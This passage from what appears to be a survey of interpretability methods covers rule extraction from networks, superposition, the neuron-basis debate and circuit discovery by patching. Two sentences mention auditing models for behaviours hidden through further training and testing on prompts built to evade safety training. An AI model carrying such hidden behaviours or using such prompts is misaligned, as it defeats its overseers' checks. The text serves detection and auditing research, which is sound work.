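NN2Rules, by Lal and Mithal, produces rules that match a ReLU network on every possible input. It works forward from the first layer and keeps a list for each neuron, where each entry pairs a condition on the inputs with a linear formula for the neuron's activation when that condition holds. For the next layer, it combines the conditions of the incoming neurons, adds their formulas using the network's weights, and works out when the total is positive. The entries are again the linear pieces of a ReLU network, with if-then conditions as their borders.

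Keeping the formula avoids the mistake that the on-off assumption causes in the example network. On (1,1), the formula for h1 gives 2 and the formula for h2 gives 1, so the output is correctly 1.

The method only works if every input is a category, such as "red" or "yellow", so researchers first have to sort numerical inputs into ranges. The program processes the inputs in a fixed order, which makes it faster but splits up rules. If x1 comes first, a rule can't include x2 without also giving a value for x1, so "x1 or x2" becomes at least two rules: "x1 is 1", and "x1 is 0 and x2 is 1".

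Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on networks with two hidden layers of 6 and 3 neurons. They don't report running times. The table gives the number of rules for a positive answer, and the results of keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Prediction | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
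| high income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| contraceptive use | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| acceptable car | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full rule sets have 100% fidelity by construction, including on the networks' mistakes. But nine hidden neurons can require almost 13,000 rules, which is too many to read. Removing rules that match no training examples makes the income list much shorter with little loss. For nursery admission and cars, it removes few rules, and the remaining ones fail to reproduce about half of the networks' errors. A black-box tree reproduced even fewer of the car network's errors (38.5%), although it matched the network on 95.1% of all test examples.

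### Why some layers resist rules

The size of a merged rule set depends on how complicated each layer's rules are. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured this complexity one layer at a time in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. They used the network's real activations as inputs to each layer, so that errors in the rules for earlier layers couldn't accumulate. For each neuron they examined, they searched for the M-of-N rule with the best balance of accuracy and complexity.

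Here, a rule's complexity is the number of conditions it would contain if written with only "and" and "or". A 3-of-4 rule expands into four combinations of three conditions, so its complexity is 12. A 5-of-13 rule expands into 1,287 combinations of five, so its complexity is 6,435. For one neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, replacing a 5-of-13 rule with a 3-of-4 rule increased the error by about 70%. A rule with a single condition had about five times the error of the 5-of-13 rule.

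Their main test used networks for recognizing handwritten digits. These had two convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on a small patch of the image, followed by a layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. In the network with ReLUs, simple rules explained the output layer with 98.7% accuracy. The layer of 128 neurons was the hardest to explain. Odense and d'Avila Garcez believe that each neuron there has many inputs that are too weak to include in a rule but that matter when added together. In Towell and Shavlik's example, by contrast, the neuron's four weak inputs could never change the result.

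Depth alone doesn't explain the difference between layers. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, allowed much simpler rules in the first three layers with little loss of accuracy. In a third network, the researchers trained the first three layers to reconstruct images, then trained the output layer to recognise digits. These hidden layers were generally easier to explain than those of the ReLU network, but no M-of-N rule they found, however complex, explained the output layer accurately. The search tried only some of the possible rules, so better ones may exist.

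Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rules may be useful for particular layers but are probably impractical for a whole deep network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend black-box methods for deep networks, partly because a concept may correspond to a pattern across many neurons rather than a single one.

### Rules for attention in transformers

Extracting a complete set of rules from a transformer would face the same growth in a much larger network. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) have a narrower aim in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They look for rules that describe what a single attention head does in GPT-2 small. They describe features rather than neurons, and obtain these features by training a sparse autoencoder on each head's output.

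They calculate two numbers from the weights. The value score measures how strongly something at an earlier position would activate the output feature if the head attended to it. The attention score measures how strongly the current token makes the head attend to it. Together these scores give three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are positive. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" if "If" came earlier in the text.
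- An absence rule applies when something attracts attention but has a negative value score. One feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" appears in the text. Attention weights add up to one, so "twitter" takes attention away from "://".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. Another first-layer feature tends to be more active when the text contains the word "games" several times.

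Methods that freeze the attention weights can't find such rules. Absence rules are also hard to find by reading the texts that activate a feature most, because those texts usually don't contain the word that suppresses the feature.

Friedman and colleagues tested skip-gram rules on 100 features from each head. About 100 rules were enough to predict fairly well whether most features were active, but features in later layers needed more rules and the predictions for them were worse. The test compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all. Prediction would probably be harder on ordinary text, where many activations are weak.

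To test the absence rules, they took texts that should activate a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a word that should suppress it. On average, the feature became less active with each copy. Their estimates of the share of features that have such a word range from over a quarter to more than half. Of the texts they examined that matched a skip-gram rule, 5% to 25% also contained something that should suppress the feature, so skip-gram rules alone will sometimes give the wrong answer.

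In the first layer, each rule refers directly to words in the text. A rule in a later layer refers to features that need rules of their own, and substituting those rules would again produce longer and longer lists. The substitution would also require rules for the MLP blocks in between, which this method leaves out.

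## Single neurons as the unit of explanation

A statement such as "neuron 2,760 in layer 28 contributed 0.8 to the logit for 'John'" may be exact, but a reader learns nothing from it until someone works out what neuron 2,760 does. Explaining that neuron by hundreds of earlier ones doesn't help if nobody can describe those either. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought language models' neurons were too muddled to describe, so they switched to other units of explanation. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the AI company Anthropic published evidence that the field had given up on neurons too early.

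### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as polysemantic if its activation is large on some inputs for each of two distinct concepts, and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both concepts. A neuron that fires on cars but doesn't affect what the model does with cars would fail the second condition. The first is much easier to check, since a researcher only has to look at the inputs on which the neuron fires.

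The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can give each concept a pattern of activation across several neurons instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic researchers published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022, studied this in networks small enough to understand fully. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts.

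We can work out how well that would function. Plot the two activations as a point in a plane, and let the five concepts, A to E, be the corners of a regular pentagon at distance 1 from the centre. A later neuron can measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction:

| Concepts present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
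| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When A occurs alone, the reading for A is by far the highest, and a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 would set the others to zero. When A and C occur together, the highest reading is for B, which is absent. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. Most concepts are rare, so a network could represent many more of them than it has neurons. In one Anthropic experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, a network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

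Superposition would undermine explanations in terms of neurons. Each of the two neurons above helps represent several concepts, and which concepts share a neuron is arbitrary. A large contribution from either neuron could reflect any of its concepts. The meaningful unit would be a direction across many neurons, which researchers would have to find by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder.

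### What learned features cost

The features these second models learn have some advantages. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a feature changes a language model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different language models yield largely the same features. The researcher can also train a few features for a coarse view or many for a detailed one, but this means that the researcher, not the network, determines the number of units in the explanation.

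A more serious problem is that the second model reproduces the original activations only approximately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, described the effect of this reconstruction error on loss, the penalty a language model receives for assigning low probability to the actual next token. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

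According to Bushnaq, papers tended to hide this by reporting loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last small improvements in a model's loss are the hardest to achieve. Bushnaq's estimate is two years old and depends on extrapolating how loss falls with computing power, which is hard to do, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind noted in a reply. Whatever the exact figure, the features still leave out part of the original computation.

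Neurons avoid these drawbacks, and Arora and colleagues found that they are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for preferring the features. The remaining question is whether anyone can explain what a neuron does.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water or river) and not blue" for a neuron in an image classifier. Their program starts with single concepts that people have labelled in a set of images, then adds "and", "or" and "not" as long as the match with the neuron's activity improves. The match is the number of places in the images where the neuron is active and the combination is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

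Suppose a neuron is active in 100 places, "water" is true in 200, and both hold in 60. The match is 60/240, or 0.25. If adding "and not blue" removes 80 places from the formula, and the neuron was active in only 5 of them, the match rises to 55/165, or 0.33.

Many neurons responded to sensible combinations of concepts, while others could be described only by joining unrelated concepts with "or". The formulas look like the rules that decompositional methods extract, but they describe only which labelled concepts coincide with the neuron's activity, not its weights or the earlier neurons that drive it. Because "or" can join any concepts, a formula can closely match a neuron's activity even if the neuron isn't coherent.

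Alex Foote and colleagues (2023) built Neuron to Graph for language models. It takes texts on which a neuron fires strongly, removes the tokens that don't affect the activation, tries substitutes for the rest, and stores the results as a graph of token sequences. The graph then predicts where the neuron will fire in new text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that precision (the share of predicted firings that are real) and recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicts) are high in early layers but gradually fall in later ones. This fits the ADAG result that nearby tokens account for a neuron's activation only in the first few layers.

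Neuron to Graph also studied neurons that were unusually easy to explain. Its models used SoLU, a nonlinearity found in few language models. SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by a softmax over the whole layer, so a large pre-activation in one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. As a result, fewer neurons fire at once and each is more likely to respond to a single concept.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an English description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, reading each one as two claims. The observational claim is that the neuron fires on all texts that mention the described concept and on no others. The causal claim is that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept, so changing the neuron's activation should change how the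 model handles the concept. To test the causal claim for a neuron described as "years after 2000", one could copy its activation from a text about 2003 into a run on a text about 1995 and see whether the model continues as if the year were later.

Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the observational test and little or no causal effect. The causal result alone is weak evidence against the descriptions, because other neurons may compensate when one is changed. The observational errors are stronger evidence, although they could come from poor descriptions or from neurons that no description fits.

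If a neuron fires for several reasons, a one-sentence description of it is bound to be poor. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses several cooperating language models to break a neuron's activations into simple components of meaning, group these into "semantic modes", and revise each mode's description after checking it against the neuron's activations. These descriptions correlated better with the activations than ones written in a single pass.

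*DUNE* (2026) splits individual neurons into subunits. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, it split a neuron that responds to both web styling and conversational prose into 24 subunits, another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose into 24, and a third that responds to chemical, biological and software-related text into 19. Many subunits had narrower themes, such as sports scores or cell biology. These are three illustrative neurons from a very small model, so they can't show how common such mixtures are.

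### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata worked on InceptionV1 when researchers first described its polysemantic neurons, and he started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

His most direct test was to retrain InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the retrained version 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. If the original had mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, a better design with the same number of neurons should not have fixed the problem so completely. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such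 as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network had stored "car" as a pattern across those neurons, later neurons should have read that pattern, but he says none do. This argument is stronger than one based on the images that make the neurons fire, because it concerns how the network uses their activations. However, it covers only one circuit in one image model, and the judgement that a neuron is "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own.

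For language models, he offers a different explanation of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds others, each related to the one before. He calls this recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

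From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles is reasonable because a gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector. But a neuron with a different job at each pole then counts as two units with one main job each, while most people would say it has two jobs.

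In 2023, the OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the models, tools and criteria have all changed. Cammarata says his own estimate depends on what counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations to include, and he advises against relying on the exact number. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

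### Grouping a neuron's firings by their causes

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question of whether the texts a neuron fires on look alike with the question of what role the neuron plays in the computation. Whether two texts share a concept is partly a matter of opinion, but attribution methods like those in the previous sections can trace which earlier neurons made this neuron fire and which later neurons used its output.

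The procedure traces a small circuit around each of the neuron's strong firings, including the upstream neurons that drive it and the downstream neurons it affects. It then sorts similar circuits into groups, or modes, and describes what the neuron does in each. CircuitLens did something similar for learned features.

In the example network, h1 fires on (1,0) because of x1 and on (0,1) because of x2, so grouping by causes alone would give it two modes. Grouping by effects would give it only one, because on both inputs h1 has an activation of 1 and adds 1 to the output. A neuron with varied causes can therefore have a single use, and the number of modes depends on how much weight a method gives to causes and to effects.

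Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal importance. Neurons with several modes had only a few. For example, one neuron for "Colorado" has a rare second mode for "Tornado". This doesn't necessarily conflict with DUNE's 24 subunits, because DUNE examined a model less than a hundredth of the size and didn't sort firings by the circuits around them. NeuronScope's modes differ from both because it groups firings by meaning. A neuron could fire on many kinds of text but through few circuits, so both methods could be right.

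They then tested whether written descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, and a separate model used the description in three ways:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the activation on each token. Putting these simulated values into the model in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that was possible to recover.
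- It wrote new passages. These made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive, because a description that only summarised existing examples would probably not lead to stronger ones. The 95% needs more careful interpretation, because random text is easy to tell apart from passages on which the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge will pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its positive answers will be correct. Passages on closely related topics would be harder to tell apart than random text.

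The 73% is a share of the most that a simulation could recover, not of the full increase in loss from ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and a simulation could recover at most 8, the description would recover about 5.8. The simulation also applies only where the neuron's activation is strong, meaning above its 97th percentile for positive activations and below its 3rd for negative ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in these ranges.

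This result is compatible with the poor causal effect that Huang and colleagues found. They tested whether a neuron controls how a model handles a concept. Tigges and colleagues measured recovery as a fraction of the damage done by ablating the neuron, so a description can recover most of that damage even if the neuron makes little difference to the model. The observational results come closer to conflicting. There, the newer study used an easier contrast, but it also used a much newer model and better tools for writing descriptions, and it considered only strong activations.

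### How many neurons a model needs at once

Descriptions of strong activations are enough only if the weak ones don't matter much. To test this, Tigges and colleagues set weak activations to zero and measured the rise in loss. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

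For a model with a loss of 2.0, this would be a rise of 0.058, which makes perplexity about 6% higher. That is small compared with the damage Bushnaq described from inserting sparse autoencoders. His warning still applies, because even a small rise in a good model's loss can undo a lot of training.

A neuron's percentile is based on its own activations across texts, but the ranking compares it with other neurons in its layer on one token. A neuron at its own 98th percentile may therefore fire more weakly than many others in its layer, and the test would then remove it even though its firing is within the range the descriptions cover.

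inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In every family of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons fell with size. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs per token is about 20 times as high.

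| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As models grow, the share of neurons involved in any one prediction can fall while the number rises, and which trend matters depends on the purpose. The rising number makes a complete account of one prediction longer, and nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions. However, that count covers the neurons that preserve everything the model does on a token. A researcher who wants to know why a model predicted "are" rather than "is" needs far fewer.

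The study also corrects the figure of 7.8% of neurons kept in Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router selects, that model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of the shared expert's neurons. When these are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the neurons in use. Ranking all the neurons together instead and keeping 12% gives the same rise in loss. The disagreement is about which neurons to count, not about the measurements, but 12% is the fairer figure for the model as a whole.

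inneratom-ai also measured how selective neurons appear, meaning how few different tokens produce a neuron's strongest activations. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity, so the same explanation may not apply there. It has also announced a study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

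### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examine what a neuron contributes to the model's output, not only what makes it fire. A neuron's output vector stays the same across all the different texts that can make it fire. They interpret these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and check their interpretations by intervention.

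One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in response to a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't include the name. Its activation is negative in both cases, so the reverse of its output vector represents "John".

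Shone and Dunlap address three reasons why researchers abandoned neurons, one of which was that neurons respond to unrelated things. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure concerns single firings, so a neuron that adds one concept with positive activations and an unrelated one with negative activations would not count toward the 1%. The finding is therefore much narrower than a claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning. By the survey's definition, even the "John" neuron might count as polysemantic, since removing it could affect answers about both password cracking and the Bible.

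The second reason was that models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is useful for decomposition methods because, although the dot product of one neuron's output weights with another's input weights is exact at any distance, a label such as "adds John" would be misleading if the vector represented something else ten layers later.

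Finally, each fact seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

This also explains why interventions on single neurons can be uninformative. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the right answer's logit, which is 3 higher than the next answer's. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none matters. Measuring their contributions would correctly show that all five support the answer, but not how many could be removed without changing it.

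Shone and Dunlap (2026) put neurons to practical use in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and the meaning of their output vectors. Without training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

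Successful steering shows that adding a neuron's vector has a predictable effect, but an ablation is needed to establish that the model itself relies on that neuron to produce the behaviour.

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts is one of the researchers who tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in 2023. Calling the essay a hunch was fair, since it describes itself as informal and a working hypothesis. That criticism applies much less to the measurements that Tigges and colleagues published three weeks after he made it.

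Another critic in *Media Monitor*'s summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neuron poles that seem to have a single describable job, because Hilton's figure is the share of a model's computation that people can explain. Someone could know what every word in a program's source code means and still not know how the program works. Labelled neurons are a starting point for layer-by-layer explanations, but most of the work of assembling them into an account of a model's behaviour would remain.

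Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The answer could decide the dispute over the unit of explanation, because each neuron might have a clear function while the model also represents other concepts only as patterns across many neurons. A list of neuron descriptions would then leave those concepts out.

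In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a further objection about the texts. One purpose of this research is to anticipate how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, and descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail there. testingthewaters asks for tests on random gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Accuracy at telling a neuron's passages from random ones doesn't show whether descriptions meet this standard.

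## Finding circuits by intervention

A good description of every neuron would still not show which ones a model needs for a particular behaviour. Researchers use interventions to find out, usually with the aim of finding a circuit. Most of this work deals with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, although the same experiments work on single neurons.

### An activation patching experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". To find out where the model handles the landmark, a researcher picks a counterfactual prompt that changes only the landmark, "The Louvre is in", and then does the following:

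1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the counterfactual run, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Score the patch by how much it changes the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every unit of interest.

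Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the counterfactual run. A patch that lowers it from 4 to 1 moves it three eighths of the way to its counterfactual value.

This experiment breaks the behaviour. One can also try to restore it by running the Louvre prompt and copying in activations from the Colosseum run. Breaking the behaviour shows which units it needs, and restoring it shows which units are enough to bring it back, and these can be different units. If a unit C is on only when A and B are both on, breaking either A or B turns C off, but restoring just one of them does nothing. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one turns C back on, but breaking just one has no effect.

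A successful restoration also doesn't mean that earlier units are irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its restored activation already reflects what the head copied.

The results also depend on the choice of score. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. In restoration experiments, however, a patch that simply damages the model can look like a partial success by this measure, because it lowers the wrong answer's logit relative to the right answer's.

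### Patching the example network

Take (1,1) as the clean input and (0,1) as the counterfactual. The output is 1 on both.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean, (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| counterfactual, (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| clean with h1 patched | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| clean with h2 patched | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| clean with both patched | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patching h1 alone lowers the output to 0, patching h2 alone raises it to 2, and patching both leaves it at 1. Turning x1 off doesn't change the output, because its effects through h1 and h2 cancel. Someone who patched only h1 might wrongly conclude that the output depends on x1, since the two inputs differ only in x1.

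Both single patches also put (h1, h2) in a state that no input produces, (1,1) in the first case and (2,0) in the second. This happens even though each neuron takes its patched value on some input. Patching in the other direction, by restoring h1 or h2 alone in the counterfactual run, creates the same two states.

The single patches still give correct information. Their effects match the relevance that LRP passed to x1 on this input, which was 1 through h1 and −1 through h2.

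### Path patching

When a researcher patches an attention head in a transformer, everything after it can react, so the result doesn't show which later components used the change. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one later component, the receiver:

1. Run the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and record all activations.
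2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its counterfactual value and all other heads held at their original values. Record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver's input with that record, and let everything after it recompute.

The second step recomputes the MLP blocks and normalisation, so an effect that passes through an MLP block still counts as direct.

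Wang and colleagues used this method to find the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their counterfactual prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones. Starting from the logits, they found three heads that copy the correct name and two that work against it. They then used the queries of the name-copying heads as the receivers and found four heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Working further back, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in total, covering 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. This circuit later served as a check on CD-T and UNPACK.

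Intervening on one component at a time did not fully show how the model does the task. Ablating all three name-copying heads together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The model also did well after the ablation of any single MLP block except the first, but it could not do the task at all when every MLP block after the first was ablated. The 26 heads therefore depend on neurons that the circuit doesn't describe.

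Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For the example network, this means

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(c + d − 1)

where a and c are copies of x1, and b and d are copies of x2. With all four at 1, the output is 1. Setting only a to 0 gives 0, and setting only c to 0 gives 2. A researcher can list the paths that supposedly matter, feed the counterfactual to all the others, and see how far the output moves.

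Researchers tested the standard account of how transformers continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the simplest version, one head records which token came before each token, and a later "induction head" uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, the paths in this version explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%. The simple account describes a real mechanism, but even the expanded version leaves about half of the heads' effect unexplained.

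### ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and the connections carry one component's output to another:

1. Start with all connections in place, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
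2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the value from the counterfactual run.
3. Measure how far the output distribution is now from the original model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection replaced for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Continue until every connection has had its turn. The ones still in place are the circuit.

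On the task of completing a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Such a search can miss an input that matters, as it does in the example network if it uses the distance from the correct output of 1 instead of the KL divergence. On the same pair of inputs, (1,1) and (0,1), with a threshold of 0.5, the search keeps the connections from x1 to h1 and h2 and from both neurons to the output. It removes both connections from x2 because x2 has the same value on the two inputs. The circuit therefore leaves out x2, even though x2 keeps the answer at 1 when x1 is off.

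With a threshold of 1.5, the search removes every connection. Replacing h1's connection moves the output to 0, which is now within the threshold, and replacing h2's connection then moves it back to 1. The empty circuit gives the right output because it is the counterfactual run, which has the same answer. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing counterfactual inputs with a different answer. With (0,0) as the counterfactual and a threshold of 0.5, all six connections stay.

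### Estimating the effect of a patch from gradients

Testing every unit separately takes at least one run of the model per unit. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (counterfactual value − clean value) × slope of the output with respect to that value

The slope comes from the clean run. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the patches. Edge attribution patching does the same for connections.

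In the example network, the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so the estimates for these neurons are exact. Patching h1 lowers its value by 1, and the slope is 1, so the output falls by 1. But the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the old value and the new one, which isn't true for the inputs. At (1,1), the slope with respect to each input is 0, so the estimated effect of replacing both with 0 is also 0, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0.

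Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope along a path. If x′ is the baseline or counterfactual input and x is the clean one, then

credit of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and the integral is the average slope along that line. In practice, programs estimate it by averaging the slope at a finite number of points on the line.

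On the path from (0,0) to (1,1), the point is (t, t) and the inputs sum to 2t. While t is below 0.5, the sum is below 1, h2 is off, and the slope of the output with respect to each input is 1. After that, h2 is on and both slopes are 0. Each slope averages 0.5 over the path, so each input gets a credit of (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two credits add up to the change in output, 1 − 0. If the path starts at (0,1) instead, the sum never drops below 1, so both slopes are 0 throughout and both inputs get zero credit. This is also correct, because the output is the same at both ends.

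Intervention and decomposition therefore overlap. Attribution patching estimates the result of an intervention without carrying it out. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate is the activation times the slope, with the sign reversed. In a plain ReLU network, activation times slope is the LRP relevance. RelP uses the same formula with slopes from its linear copy. Integrated gradients also satisfies conservation, as decompositions do, except that its credits add up to the change from the baseline rather than to the output itself. Its credit of 0.5 for each input matches the LRP result when the bias of h2 is divided equally. These methods are interventionist because a researcher can check each estimate by running the actual patch.

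### Counterfactuals, replacement values and thresholds

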